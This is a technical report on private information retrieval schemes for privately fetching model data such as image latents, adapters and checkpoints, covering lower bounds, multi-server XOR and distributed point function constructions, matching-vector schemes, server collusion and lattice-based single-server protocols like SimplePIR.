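# Private Information Retrieval for Downloading Model Data: Communication and Server Computation

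## The problem, its costs and two basic limits

Private information retrieval (PIR) is a cryptographic protocol that lets a client fetch one record from a server's database without the server learning which record it was. Chor, Goldreich and colleagues (1998), in *Private Information Retrieval*, gave the example of an investor who wants to look up a stock without revealing which one. The same problem arises when a phone or laptop fetches one item from a public catalogue of data for neural networks. The item might be an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, or a latent, which is a compact array of numbers that a network's encoder produces and a decoder on the device turns back into a picture or a sound. It might also be a checkpoint, a saved copy of all of a model's weights (the numbers set during training). Often it is an adapter, a small set of weights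 that specialises a base model the device already has. Developers add these few trainable weights to a model and leave most of its original weights frozen (*CryptPEFT*, 2025).

Because the catalogue is public, the server knows which item is at each position, so the position a user requests reveals the item's content. A request for an adapter that reads oncology notes suggests that the user has cancer or treats it. A request for a latent reveals as much as a request for the picture, since the server can run the decoder too. Transport encryption hides the request from eavesdroppers but not from the server, which decrypts it.

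### What the definition promises

In the simplest PIR protocol, the client sends one query and gets one answer. The client computes a query q = Q(i, r) from the index i of the record it wants and some random bits r. The server computes an answer A(x, q) from its database x and the query. The client then applies a reconstruction function R to the answer, i and r. Chor and colleagues require these functions to meet two conditions.

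- *Correctness*: for every database x, every index i and every choice of r, the client ends up with record i of x.
- *Privacy*: for any two indices i and j, and every possible query q, Pr(Q(i, r) = q) = Pr(Q(j, r) = q), where the probability is over the random bits r.

The second condition means that the server receives the same distribution of messages whichever record the client wants. The messages therefore carry no information about the index, and no amount of computing power can extract it. With several servers, the equation must hold for each server's query taken alone. The condition limits only what the query reveals. An operator who already believes that most clients want one popular adapter will still believe so after seeing the query.

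Most practical schemes use a weaker, computational version. *Reducing the Servers' Computation in Private Information Retrieval* (Beimel, Ishai and Malkin, 2004) requires that, for any efficient test a server might run on a query, the probability of a positive result differ between any two indices by only a negligible amount, meaning one that shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in the database's length. In practice, designers choose parameters so that the best known attack would take an infeasible number of steps. Nearly all the current single-server systems compared in *High-Throughput Private Information Retrieval with on-CPU Accelerators* (Kim, 2026) are designed for about 128 bits of security, or roughly 2^128 steps.

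Neither version hides who is asking or when, because the server sees the network address and time of each connection. It can also count the queries. Apple's phones use PIR to check incoming calls against a provider's list of spam numbers. Apple's *Understanding how Live Caller ID Lookup preserves privacy* describes how the phones also hide who is asking, using relays that strip the phone's network address and anonymous tokens that prove a user has registered without identifying the user. PIR by itself also doesn't stop clients from learning more than the one record they requested, and it assumes that the server follows the protocol. A later section covers leaks and failures that fall outside the definition of PIR.

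### What a query costs

A protocol can satisfy both conditions without cryptography by having the client download the whole database, whichever record it wants, and pick out that record locally. Researchers call this the trivial solution, and every other protocol has to use less of some resource that matters. *Recent Advances in Private Information Retrieval* (Wu, 2026) therefore adds a third requirement to the usual two, that communication must grow more slowly than the database.

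This report considers five costs: upload (bytes sent from client to server), download (bytes sent from server to client), server computation, client storage and server storage. Throughout, N is the number of records, R is the length of one record in bytes, D = N × R is the size of the database in bytes, and s is the number of servers.

Reducing what the client stores can require larger uploads and more server memory, as Kim's measurements on a 1 GB database of 32 KB records show. A client of SimplePIR, a scheme from 2023, uploads 64 KB and downloads 211 KB for each query, but before its first query it must download and keep 211 MB of data about the database, known as a hint. A client of Kim's own system, AltoPIR, stores nothing, but it uploads 192 KB per query, three times as much as with SimplePIR. It downloads 112 KB, so its expansion factor, the bytes received divided by the bytes wanted,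 is 112/32 = 3.5. To avoid the hint, the AltoPIR server keeps about 1 GB of precomputed data in memory in addition to the database. For records of this length, that amount is the same however many records there are.

Theorists tend to measure the server's work by the number of bits it reads, which suits proofs that some amount of work is unavoidable. Engineers time the server and report throughput, the database's size divided by the server time spent on one query. *From Lattices to Tensor Cores* (Sabhnani and Wu, 2026) reports that a graphics processor answers a query on a 4 GB database in 8.2 milliseconds, a throughput of 488 GB per second. The client in that example receives a single 32 KB record, so throughput is not a rate of delivery, though the unit can suggest one.

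### Computing on encrypted numbers

Most single-server schemes rest on linearly homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If E(m) denotes an encryption of the number m, the server can turn E(a) and E(b) into an encryption of a + b, and can turn E(a) and a plain number c into an encryption of c × a. The encryption is also randomised, so two encryptions of 0 look unrelated. Without the key, nobody can feasibly tell either of them from an encryption of 1.

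Take a database of four records holding the numbers 7, 12, 5 and 9, and a client that wants the second. The client sends four ciphertexts, E(0), E(1), E(0), E(0). The server multiplies each record by the ciphertext in the same position and adds up the results:

7 × E(0) + 12 × E(1) + 5 × E(0) + 9 × E(0) = E(12).

The server returns this one ciphertext, which the client decrypts to 12. The server does the same arithmetic whichever record the client requests, on inputs that look random to it. Wu points out that the server never has to multiply two encrypted numbers, since it holds the database unencrypted. It can therefore avoid schemes that allow such products, which require much more computation.

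Real records are longer than one number, so the server repeats the sum for each piece of the record. Kim counts one ciphertext per byte, or 32,768 ciphertexts for a 32 KB record before any compression. The query is also long, with one ciphertext for every record in the database. Later sections describe how to shrink both the query and the reply. In schemes based on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering a secret from noisy linear equations, every ciphertext also contains a small random error, called noise. Multiplying by the records and summing makes the noise grow, and decryption succeeds only while the total stays below a fixed bound. This bound limits how much data the server can pack into each number. *Can Verifiable PIR Match the Online Efficiency of SimplePIR?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the bound for the scheme behind SimplePIR.

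### Three example catalogues

Whether PIR is affordable depends heavily on the shape of the database, so the calculations from here on use three invented catalogues.

The first catalogue holds 131,072 image latents. A common type of image encoder shrinks each side of a picture by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers at each position, so a 512 × 512 picture becomes a 64 × 64 × 4 array. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, its 16,384 numbers take 32,768 bytes, or 32 KB. The whole catalogue takes 4 GB, which matches Sabhnani and Wu's benchmark database. A service might well store pictures this way. *LatentStore* (2026), a storage system for AI-generated images, keeps losslessly compressed latents that average about 20% of the size of the decoded images. The catalogue here leaves its latents uncompressed because compression makes some records longer than others. Unless the server padded them to a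 common length, the length of an answer would give a clue about which record was requested.

The second catalogue has 10,000 adapters of 100 MB each, and the third has 1,000 checkpoints of 16 GB each, about the size of a model with eight billion weights at two bytes per weight. The table also shows how long it takes, over a connection of 100 megabits per second, to download one record without hiding which one it is, and to download the whole catalogue.

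| Catalogue | Records (N) | Record length (R) | Total (D) | One record | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | 131,072 | 32 KB | 4 GB | 3 milliseconds | 6 minutes |
| Adapters | 10,000 | 100 MB | 1 TB | 8 seconds | 22 hours |
| Checkpoints | 1,000 | 16 GB | 16 TB | 21 minutes | 15 days |

(The latent sizes use powers of two and the others powers of ten, a difference of at most 7%.)

For the latents, the trivial solution of downloading the whole catalogue is a plausible option. The download takes six minutes and 4 GB of storage, and the client can then make unlimited private lookups until the catalogue changes. Sabhnani and Wu's system exchanges 688 KB per query on a database of this shape, so a client would have to fetch about 6,000 latents before downloading the whole catalogue used less communication. Downloading everything also used to be faster than querying privately. Wu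 puts the throughput of the first single-server schemes at tens of kilobytes per second, often slower than the network. At 50 KB per second, the server would take about a day to answer one query to the latent catalogue.

### With one server and perfect privacy, the client must download everything

Chor and colleagues proved that in any single-server protocol that is private against unlimited computing power, the client and server must exchange at least n bits, where n is the length of the database in bits. Their proof counts transcripts, which are the full sequences of messages that the client and server exchange.

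1. Fix an index i, and suppose that clients asking for record i can produce fewer than 2^n different transcripts in all.
2. There are 2^n possible databases of n bits, and each leads to at least one transcript. So two different databases, x and y, must share a transcript. Call it C.
3. Since x and y are different, they differ in some record j.
4. By privacy, a server that holds x and sees C must not be able to rule out j. So C can also occur when the database is x and the client wants j. The same goes for y.
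5. The client's messages depend only on its index, its random bits and what it has received so far. Take a client that wants j and whose random bits lead to C when the database is x. Those same random bits can lead to C when the database is y, and the client then computes the same output. But record j differs between x and y, so one of the two outputs is wrong, which contradicts correctness.

There must therefore be at least 2^n transcripts, and distinguishing them takes n bits. The proof holds for any number of rounds of communication.

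Suppose a client wants the first bit of a two-bit database and the server sends only that bit. There are four possible databases but only two possible transcripts, "0" and "1". Databases 00 and 01 both produce the transcript "0", though they differ in the second bit. Privacy would require that a client who wants the second bit could also receive "0" from either database, and that client could not tell what its bit was. Chor and colleagues note that without the privacy condition, log n + 1 bits of communication are enough to fetch one bit from an n-bit database, with log n bits for the index and one for the reply.

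Both known ways around the limit make step 4 fail. With several servers, each sees only its own part of the transcript, which can be compatible with every index even though the whole transcript is not. With computational privacy, C can be impossible for index j, provided the server cannot feasibly find this out. In the four-record example, the encryption of (0, 1, 0, 0) could never have come from a client that wanted the third record, but the server would have to break the encryption to notice. Chor and colleagues credit the second approach to Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky, who in 1997 built a single-server protocol whose communication grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, assuming that a certain problem in number theory is hard.

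### Servers that store only the database must read all of it

Sending fewer bytes does not reduce the server's work. Beimel and colleagues proved that if the servers store only the database, the expected number of bits they read per query is at least n, the length of the database.

A single server has to read every record on practically every query. If it answers without reading record j, its answer does not depend on what record j contains, so the client cannot have learned record j from it. Skipping record j therefore reveals to the server that the client did not want it, which breaks privacy. In terms of probability, the server must read record j every time the client wants it, and privacy then requires the server to read j just as often, up to a negligible difference, when the client wants another record. The same holds for every j. In the four-record example, three of the four multiplications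 contribute nothing to the result, but the server cannot leave them out because the query hides which three they are.

With several servers, the bound applies to the total number of record reads across them. If the client wants record j, at least one server has to read it, so the servers' probabilities of reading j add up to at least 1. Privacy requires each server's probability to be the same whichever record the client wants, so the sum is at least 1 for every query. Adding these sums over all N records gives at least N record reads on average.

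The qualifier "on average" is needed because some runs require little server work. Beimel and colleagues give a two-server protocol in which, with probability 1/N, the client asks the first server for the record it wants and asks the second for nothing. Otherwise, it asks the first server for a random other record and the second for the whole database. The first server always receives a uniformly random index, and the second receives a request that doesn't depend on the wanted index, so neither learns which record the client wants. With four records, the servers read one record a quarter of the time and five records the rest of the time. They therefore read an average of 1/4 + 15/4 = 4 records, the size of the full database.

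Computational privacy avoids the first limit but not this one, which Beimel and colleagues note still holds with only a negligible loss. Its effect varies widely across the catalogues. According to Wu, an ordinary processor reads from memory at about 10 GB per second. At that rate, one pass takes about 0.4 seconds for the latents, 100 seconds for the adapters and 27 minutes for the checkpoints. The checkpoint figure is optimistic because it assumes that all 16 TB fit in memory, while Kim puts the capacity of a server processor at several terabytes.

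Chor and colleagues suggested cutting the server's work by giving up some privacy. The operator divides the catalogue into portions, and the client openly names a portion and uses PIR only inside it. With ten portions of 1,000 adapters, the server reads 100 GB per query instead of 1 TB. How much this reveals depends on the division. If one portion holds all the medical adapters, naming it reveals most of what the client wanted to hide, whereas a random division reveals much less about the subject. Cutting the work without giving up privacy requires dropping the assumption that the servers store only the database. In *Doubly-Efficient Private Information Retrieval from Modular Forms*, Henzinger and Ragavan (2026) have the servers preprocess the database once into a different data structure and then read only part of it for each query.

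## Several servers that do not pool their queries

Two servers that each hold a copy of the database can answer a private query without encryption, using only exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕). XOR compares two bit strings position by position and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Any string XORed with itself gives all zeros, so a record included twice in an XOR sum cancels out.

### A random subset and its near-copy

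The database holds the same four records as before, 7, 12, 5 and 9, or 0111, 1100, 0101 and 1001 in binary. The client again wants the second. The basic scheme of Chor and colleagues works as follows.

1. The client tosses a coin for each record and puts the records that come up heads into a set, say {1, 4}. It sends this set to server A.
2. The client flips the membership of record 2, adding it if it is absent and removing it if it is present. It sends the result, {1, 2, 4}, to server B.
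3. Each server XORs the records in its set. Server A returns 0111 ⊕ 1001 = 1110, and server B returns 0111 ⊕ 1100 ⊕ 1001 = 0010.
4. The client XORs the answers: 1110 ⊕ 0010 = 1100, which is 12.

Server A's set comes from fair coin tosses that don't depend on the index. Server B's set differs from it in one position, but a reversed coin toss is still equally likely to be heads or tails, so server B also sees each of the 16 possible sets with equal probability. Neither server learns anything about the index, however much computing power it has.

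A set takes one bit per record, so for the latent catalogue the client sends each server 131,072 bits, or 16 KB. Each server returns 32 KB. The total is 96 KB, compared with 688 KB for Sabhnani and Wu's single-server system on a database of the same shape, and the expansion factor is 2. Each server reads about half the records, so the two together read N records on average, which is the minimum that Beimel and colleagues proved. Each server's scan takes half as long as a full pass, or about 0.2 seconds for the latents.

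The upload matters less as records get longer. Chor and colleagues note that if the number of records is no larger than the number of bits in one record, the total traffic is at most four times the record's length. All three catalogues meet that condition. An adapter query sends 1,250 bytes to each server and downloads 100 MB from each, so almost all the overhead comes from the second 100 MB answer. A later section covers how far the download can shrink.

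### Squares and cubes

For a database of single bits, this scheme saves no communication, because the client uploads n bits to each server to learn one. Arranging the bits in a square reduces the total. With 2^20 bits in a 1,024 × 1,024 square, the client picks a random set of columns, which takes 1,024 bits to describe. It sends this set to server A and the same set with the wanted column flipped to server B. For each row, each server XORs the bits in its set of columns and returns the resulting bit. The client XORs the two servers' answers to recover the wanted column and keeps the bit it needs. Uploads and downloads total 4√n = 4,096 bits, instead of about two million.

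The square arrangement shortens the upload but lengthens the download, which is the wrong tradeoff for long records. Grouping the latent server's records in pairs, for example, would reduce the upload to each server to 8 KB but increase the answer to 64 KB.

With more servers, the client can shorten the upload and still receive only one record's length from each. Suppose four servers hold the latents in a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns. The client picks a random set of rows and a random set of columns, then makes a second version of each with the wanted row or column flipped. It sends each server a different combination of one row set and one column set, and the server XORs the records where those rows and columns cross. The client then XORs the four replies. The wanted record is in exactly one of them, because its row is in only one row set and its column in only one column set. Any other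 record has a different row or column, which is in both versions of its set or neither, so the record appears in an even number of replies and cancels.

Each server now receives 768 bits, or 96 bytes, instead of 16 KB. But the four servers together send 128 KB, up from 64 KB with two servers, so the total communication rises from 96 KB to a little over 128 KB.

Chor and colleagues extend the grid to a cube, which needs eight servers, and then reduce the number to two by having each server also answer for three others. Each of those three servers' queries would differ from its own by one flipped position along one axis. The server can't tell which position is flipped, so it sends the answer for every possibility. For a database of n bits, the total communication is 12·n^(1/3) + 2 bits, which remained the two-server record for almost twenty years. On the latents, though, each server would send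 154 answers of 32 KB, so the two together would send nearly 10 MB for one picture.

### Distributed point functions

A catalogue of long records requires a short query and only one answer per server. The random set is long only because the client lists every member, so if a short key could generate the set, the client could send the key instead. This is difficult because the two servers' sets must differ only at the wanted record, and neither key may reveal which record that is.

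A distributed point function is a pair of keys that expand into two N-bit strings whose XOR has a single 1, at the wanted index. Gilboa and Ishai introduced the idea in 2014. *Function Secret Sharing* (Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai, 2020) gives a version with much shorter keys. That version uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from random.

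Each record corresponds to one leaf of a binary tree. Each server works down the tree from the root and computes a label at every node, consisting of a seed and one extra bit, the control bit. The keys ensure that, at every level, the servers hold identical labels at nodes off the path to the wanted leaf, while at the node on the path their seeds are unrelated and their control bits differ.

1. At the root, the client gives each server its own random seed. Server A's control bit is 0 and server B's is 1.
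2. To go down a level, a server feeds a node's seed to the generator, which produces a seed and a control bit for each of the two children. Off the path, identical seeds give identical children, so nothing more is necessary.
3. On the path, unrelated seeds give unrelated children on both sides. One child continues the path and should stay that way. The other leaves the path, so its two labels have to become equal.
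4. The client knows both root seeds and can run both computations in advance. For each level it works out a correction word, which contains the XOR of the two seeds at the child that leaves the path, along with two bits that set the control bits right. Both keys carry the same correction words.
5. A server XORs the correction word into its children only where its control bit is 1. On the path exactly one server does so, which makes the departing child's labels equal. Off the path either both servers do it or neither does, so equal labels stay equal.
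6. At the leaves, the control bits form the string. They agree everywhere except at the wanted record.

If the client wants the second of four records, the correction at the first level makes the right half of the tree identical for both servers, so their bits for records 3 and 4 match. The correction at the next level makes their bits for record 1 match. Server A might end up with 1001 and server B with 1101, which are the sets {1, 4} and {1, 2, 4} again.

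A server with only one key cannot find the path, because each correction word combines output from both servers' seeds. The output from the other server's seed looks random to anyone without that seed, so it masks the rest of the correction word.

The key grows with log N, the number of levels in the tree, instead of with N. For the latents, the formula of Boyle and colleagues gives 1,673 bits, or about 209 bytes, compared with 16 KB in the plain scheme. The tree has 17 levels but can stop after 11, because a seed at that depth has enough bits for the 64 leaves below it. The two servers still return 32 KB each, so the total is a little over 64 KB. For the 1,000 checkpoints, the query shrinks only from 125 bytes to 96, which is negligible beside a 32 GB download.

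The servers' work hardly changes. Each server expands its key with roughly N/64 AES cipher operations, about 2,000 for the latents, and still XORs about half of the 4 GB.

The same keys let a client search by name when it doesn't know a record's position. If every adapter has an 80-bit identifier, the client makes keys for a tree with 2^80 leaves, and the servers evaluate only the leaves that correspond to adapters they hold. For this search, Boyle and colleagues give a key size of 9,800 bits, or about 1.2 KB, and computation of 73 AES operations per identifier. An answer of all zeros means no adapter has that identifier.

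The client gives up perfect privacy in exchange for short keys, since a server with unlimited computing power could search for seeds that fit its key. The scheme assumes a pseudorandom generator, which is a mild assumption in cryptography because such a generator exists if any one-way function does. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. Single-server PIR with less communication than the database implies public-key encryption, which takes stronger assumptions. According to Boyle, Gilboa and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Distributed Point Functions*, schemes of this kind need a one-way function whenever the honest servers are not a majority, which includes the case of one honest server out of two. For three servers of which at most one is dishonest, the same paper builds keys that are private even against unlimited computing power, up to a tiny statistical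 error, and that grow more slowly than any fixed power of N.

### A short sum that tests for the wanted record

Matching-vector schemes also combine short queries with privacy that doesn't depend on any computational assumption. They start from the fact that record i equals the sum over all j of record j times [i = j], where the bracket is 1 if the two indices are equal and 0 otherwise. The servers can't compute the bracket because they don't know i. The schemes therefore write it as a sum of a few terms and give each server one term in disguised form.

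A small case shows how. Give the wanted record the number b = 0 and every other record b = 1. Then

[j is the wanted record] = ½ + ½ × (−1)^b.

There are two servers, one for each term. The records are 7, 12, 5 and 9, and the client wants record 2, so its b-values are 1, 0, 1, 1. It draws random bits, say 0, 1, 1, 0, and sends them to server A. It then adds the b-values to the random bits without carrying and sends the result, 1, 1, 0, 1, to server B. Each server adds the records where its bit is 0, subtracts those where its bit is 1, and halves the total.

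- Server A: (7 − 12 − 5 + 9)/2 = −½
- Server B: (−7 − 12 + 5 − 9)/2 = −11½

The answers sum to −12. Only record 2 has the same sign at both servers, so the other records cancel. The client's random bit for record 2 was 1, which made the sign negative, so the client reverses the sign and gets 12.

The queries here are as long as in the XOR scheme. To shorten them, designers replace the b-values with inner products of short vectors. Each index i gets a vector u_i and each record j a vector v_j, with entries that are whole numbers modulo some m, chosen so that the inner product ⟨u_i, v_j⟩ is 0 exactly when i = j. In place of −1 they use a number γ in a finite field whose m-th power is 1 and whose smaller powers are not. They then look for a polynomial P with s terms, α₁X^(c₁) + … + α_sX^(c_s), that equals 1 at X = 1 and 0 at every other power of γ that the inner products can produce. This gives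 the identity

[i = j] = α₁·γ^(c₁⟨u_i, v_j⟩) + … + α_s·γ^(c_s⟨u_i, v_j⟩).

The client draws a random vector r and sends r + c_t·u_i to server t, so each server receives a uniformly random vector. The server returns the sum over all j of record j × α_t × γ^⟨r + c_t·u_i, v_j⟩. The s answers add up to record i times γ^⟨r, v_i⟩, and the client divides out that factor, which it can compute because it has r. Henzinger and Ragavan derive the protocol this way, and their scheme with preprocessing adapts the same identity.

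The number of terms therefore sets the number of servers, and the length of the vectors sets the upload. Shorter vectors tend to require more terms. If m is a fixed prime, the vectors' length must grow as a fixed power of n. If m is a product of k different primes, the vectors can be far shorter, about exp((log n)^(1/k)) ignoring factors of log log n. But the inner products can then take 2^k − 1 values besides 0, and P must vanish at all of them. The obvious polynomial that does so has 2^k terms.

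### From Yekhanin to Gupte and Ragavan

Until 2007, every scheme with a fixed number of servers needed communication that grew as some fixed power of n. Yekhanin then found a three-server protocol whose communication grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, provided there are infinitely many Mersenne primes (primes one less than a power of two). In 2009 Efremenko removed the need for this assumption and cut the communication to about exp(√log n). For m = 7 × 73 = 511, Efremenko found a polynomial with three terms instead of the obvious one with four, so the scheme needs one fewer server. Chee and colleagues later found 50 more such values of m by computer search (Zhang 2025, *A Unified Framework for Constructing Information-Theoretic Private Information Retrieval*). The n^(1/3) cube scheme remained the best known for two servers until 2015, when Dvir and Gopi matched Efremenko's communication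 using only two servers by having each server return derivatives of its sum as well as the sum.

Ghasemi, Kopparty and Sudan combined derivatives with short polynomials in 2025. Ghasemi and Kopparty then proved that a suitable polynomial for k primes needs at least k + 1 terms, while the shortest known ones had a number of terms exponential in k. Gupte and Ragavan (2026), in *Exponentially Fewer-Server PIR from Sparser S-Decoding Polynomials*, first released in July, close the gap with polynomials of exactly k + 1 terms. For any fixed number of servers s, the communication becomes

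exp(O((log n)^(1/s) × (log log n)^(1 − 1/s))).

The table gives the number of servers each approach needs to reduce communication to about exp((log n)^(1/r)), again ignoring factors of log log n.

| r | Efremenko; Chee and colleagues | Dvir and Gopi | Ghasemi, Kopparty and Sudan | Gupte and Ragavan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 18 | 16 | 9 | 5 |
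| 9 | 162 | 256 | 81 | 9 |

The improvement applies only to four or more servers. The general result assumes a conjecture in number theory that for every k greater than 1, there is a prime q, at least k + 1, and k different exponents d, each at least 6, for which q^d − 1 has a prime factor almost as large as itself, meaning at least (q^d − 1)^(1 − 1/(3k)). Two older conjectures would each imply this one. One is the generalized repunit conjecture, that for any prime q, infinitely many of the numbers written 11…1 in base q are prime. For up to 15 servers, the result holds without any conjecture because Gupte and Ragavan found suitable primes by computer.

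OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro discovered the main theorem and its proof in conversation with Gupte and Ragavan. They had asked it only to search for polynomials shorter than the known ones when m has three or four prime factors. After a few rounds of prompting, it found a general way to produce many of them, including one with five terms for four primes, the fewest possible. With further prompting, it generalised the method to every k. Gupte and Ragavan checked all the proofs by hand and chose the follow-up questions, which they pursued with the help of several models.

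None of this reduces the communication needed to fetch a latent. The bounds describe growth as n becomes very large, and the explicit constructions use primes with around a million binary digits. One number modulo such a prime takes up about 125 KB, some 600 times the length of the distributed point function key for the latents. Other schemes with perfect privacy are more practical. One three-server protocol, which Boyle and colleagues compared with their own in 2020, exchanges about 14·N^(1/4) bits to fetch one bit, or roughly 270 bits for a database of 131,072 bits. For the latents, it would save a few hundred bytes of upload, but the third server would add at least another 32 KB of download.

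### Who would run the second server?

If the two servers in the XOR scheme compare their queries, {1, 4} and {1, 2, 4}, they learn that the client requested index 2, the only element that is not in both sets. With distributed point functions, they expand both keys and find the one position where the strings differ. In a matching-vector scheme, they subtract one query from another and get a multiple of u_i. Each comparison is easy, and the client cannot detect it. The servers can also keep their queries and compare them years later. A hacker who copies both logs, or a court that orders both operators to hand them over, learns every request in them. The log of a single-server scheme stays unreadable unless someone breaks the encryption.

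Chor and colleagues defended the assumption that servers do not collude by arguing that the servers would be businesses selling private access. Exposure would be "as if a bank were caught in fraud", so colluding would be far too risky. That argument works only if collusion is likely to be detected, and servers that exchange logs leave no trace in the protocol. Gong, Henry and colleagues (2022) address this weakness in *More is Merrier*, arguing that collusion becomes less likely when many more servers are available than a query needs. However, it is hard to find even one independent operator for a catalogue of model data.

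If the provider runs both servers, users have no protection from it, even if the servers are in different data centres. Renting the second machine from a cloud company adds little protection if the provider still controls the software on it and can read its logs. The second operator has to be an organisation that runs its own server and would refuse to share the queries it receives. A university, a non-profit or a rival company could do this for openly licensed adapters and checkpoints, since anyone may copy the files. A provider that charges for its catalogue would have to give a complete copy to an outside organisation.

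The outsider also does far more work than an ordinary mirror site. To serve one 100 MB adapter, a mirror reads 100 MB, while a PIR server reads about 500 GB, or 5,000 times as much. If the provider pays for this work, the outsider depends financially on the party it is supposed to be independent of.

The copies must also match exactly. If server B has installed a new version of adapter 4 and server A has not, adapter 4 no longer cancels, and about half of all queries for other adapters return corrupted data. The operators therefore need to coordinate every update. Chor and colleagues allow for such contact, but it keeps the two organisations in regular touch.

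Using more servers can protect against partial collusion. In the XOR scheme with three servers, the client sends independent random sets to two of them and sends the third the set that makes the wanted record appear an odd number of times overall and every other record an even number. Any two servers can then pool their queries and learn nothing. Retrieving a latent takes 48 KB of upload and 96 KB of download, 1.5 times as much as with two servers. The increase is larger for schemes with shorter queries. In the formula that Zhang gives for a 2005 protocol by Woodruff and Yekhanin, three servers need communication of order n^(1/5) if none of them collude, and of order √n if any two may. Distributed point functions also lose much of their advantage. When all but one of three or more servers may collude, the best construction from pseudorandom generators that Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai knew of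 in 2020 had keys that grow with √N instead of log N.

Even with more servers, the client must trust at least one operator not to share the queries it receives. If a user stands to lose more from exposure than the servers do, Chor and colleagues advise using single-server PIR with computational privacy rather than a scheme that depends on the servers not colluding.

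## One server multiplying its database by an encrypted query

A client that uses only one server has to encrypt its query. *Replication is not needed* (Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky, 1997) presented the first such scheme. It works like the earlier four-record example, in which the client encrypts a 1 for the position it wants and a 0 for every other position.

Their scheme encrypts single bits with a method by Goldwasser and Micali. The client multiplies two secret primes and sends the server the product, M. A number is a quadratic residue modulo M if it is the remainder when some square is divided by M. Anyone who knows the primes can test for this quickly, but for suitably chosen numbers nobody knows a fast test without them. The client encrypts 0 as a random residue and 1 as a random non-residue. The product of two residues is a residue, and the product of a residue and a non-residue is a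 non-residue. The server multiplies the client's ciphertexts at every position where the database holds a 1, and the result is a non-residue exactly when the wanted bit is 1.

### A square layout and a second query

In this form the query is longer than the database, because the client sends a ciphertext of perhaps 1,024 bits for every bit stored. Arranging the database as a square, as in the two-server scheme, shortens the query. The client sends one ciphertext per column, and the server returns one per row. The client then decrypts the returned ciphertexts to get the wanted column. For 1 GB of one-bit records, the client and server each send about 12 MB.

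The client needs only one of the ciphertexts in that reply and can fetch it privately too. The server keeps the reply and treats it as a second, much smaller database, and the client sends a second encrypted list with its 1 at the wanted row. Since the encryption handles one bit at a time, the server splits each 1,024-bit ciphertext into bits and selects each bit separately. It returns 1,024 ciphertexts of 1,024 bits, or 128 KB, regardless of the database's size.

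The same step can be repeated. In *A Survey of Single-Database PIR*, Ostrovsky and Skeith work out the costs for a database arranged in d dimensions. The client sends d × N^(1/d) ciphertexts, and each dimension after the first multiplies the size of the reply by the number of pieces the server has to split a ciphertext into, which is 1,024 here. Going from two dimensions to three would cut the upload for the 1 GB database from about 24 MB to under 1 MB, but the reply would grow from 128 KB to 128 MB. Later designers kept the structure but used encryption that expands the data less. Using a method by Damgård and Jurik, Lipmaa reduced the total communication to roughly the key length times the square of log N.

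### The case for downloading everything

These improvements all reduced communication. In 2007, Sion and Carbunar argued in *On the Computational Practicality of Private Information Retrieval* that computation was the main obstacle, and that no single-server scheme then known could be faster than sending the client the whole database.

Sion and Carbunar compared the time the server needs to process one bit of the database with the time it needs to send that bit. In the 1997 scheme, the server performs about one multiplication of 1,024-bit numbers for every bit of the database. Each multiplication took about 3,700 nanoseconds on a 3.6 GHz Pentium 4, while a home connection of 10 megabits per second sent a bit in 100 nanoseconds. Processing a bit therefore took over 30 times as long as sending it, even though they counted only the multiplications in the private scheme's time. For a 10 MB database,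 the private scheme was faster than sending the whole database only on connections below about 210 kilobits per second.

Sion and Carbunar didn't expect faster processors to help much. Processing power was growing about 100-fold per decade and network speed 57-fold, but faster processors also help attackers factor M, so M has to get longer. The recommended length was due to rise from 1,024 bits to 2,048 after 2010 and 3,072 after 2030, and multiplication time grows with the square of the length. They forecast that PIR would remain at least ten times slower than downloading until 2035. They also warned that a server could store queries and read them once factoring M became feasible.

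The argument also applied to schemes with less communication, because most of them required even more arithmetic per bit. Sion and Carbunar recommended looking for "novel hard problems that allow cheaper server-side arithmetic", and learning with errors turned out to be one.

### Encryption with 32-bit numbers

LWE encryption hides a list of numbers u by computing

b = A·s + e + Δ·u (mod q).

- *q* is the modulus. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by q.
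- *A* is a public matrix of random numbers between 0 and q − 1. It has one row for each number in u, and n columns.
- *s* is the secret key, a list of n random numbers that only the client knows. (In this section, s is not the number of servers, and n is not the length of the database.)
- *e* is a list of small random errors, one for each number in u.
- *u* is the message, a list of numbers between 0 and p − 1, where p is much smaller than q.
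- *Δ* is q/p, rounded down. Multiplying by Δ spaces the possible messages far apart, which leaves room for the errors between them.

To decrypt, the client subtracts A·s from b, which leaves Δ·u + e. It then rounds each number to the nearest multiple of Δ and divides by Δ. This works as long as every error is smaller than Δ/2 (Menon and Wu, 2024, *YPIR*).

Without the errors e, anyone who knew A and enough values of A·s could find s by solving simultaneous equations. The LWE assumption is that A·s + e looks like a list of uniformly random numbers to anyone who doesn't know s. Adding Δ·u to such a list gives another list that looks random, so b reveals nothing about u.

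*One Server for the Price of Two* (Henzinger, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses this encryption in SimplePIR with n = 1,024, q = 2^32 and errors with a standard deviation of 6.4. With this choice of q, each number fits in one 32-bit machine word, and the processor reduces results modulo q automatically by dropping any overflow.

### How SimplePIR moves most of the work before the query

LWE ciphertexts are large, which is a serious drawback for PIR. A complete ciphertext for one number consists of a value in b and the matching row of A, so encrypting about one byte takes 1,025 words. The scheme would be far too slow if the server had to process all of them for every query. But A doesn't depend on the message, so the server can multiply the database by A once, in advance.

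The server arranges the database as a square matrix DB whose entries are numbers below p.

1. The server and all clients derive the same matrix A from a short public seed, so nobody has to transmit it.
2. Before any query, the server computes H = DB·A. This is the hint, which each client downloads and keeps.
3. A client that wants the entry in row i and column j picks a new s and a new e. It sends b = A·s + e + Δ·u, where u is 1 at position j and 0 elsewhere.
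4. The server returns DB·b.
5. The client computes DB·b − H·s, takes the number in row i, rounds it to the nearest multiple of Δ and divides by Δ.

The last step works because DB·b = DB·A·s + DB·e + Δ·DB·u. The first term is H·s, which the client can compute from the hint and its secret. The product DB·u is column j of the database. Subtracting H·s leaves column j multiplied by Δ, plus the noise DB·e.

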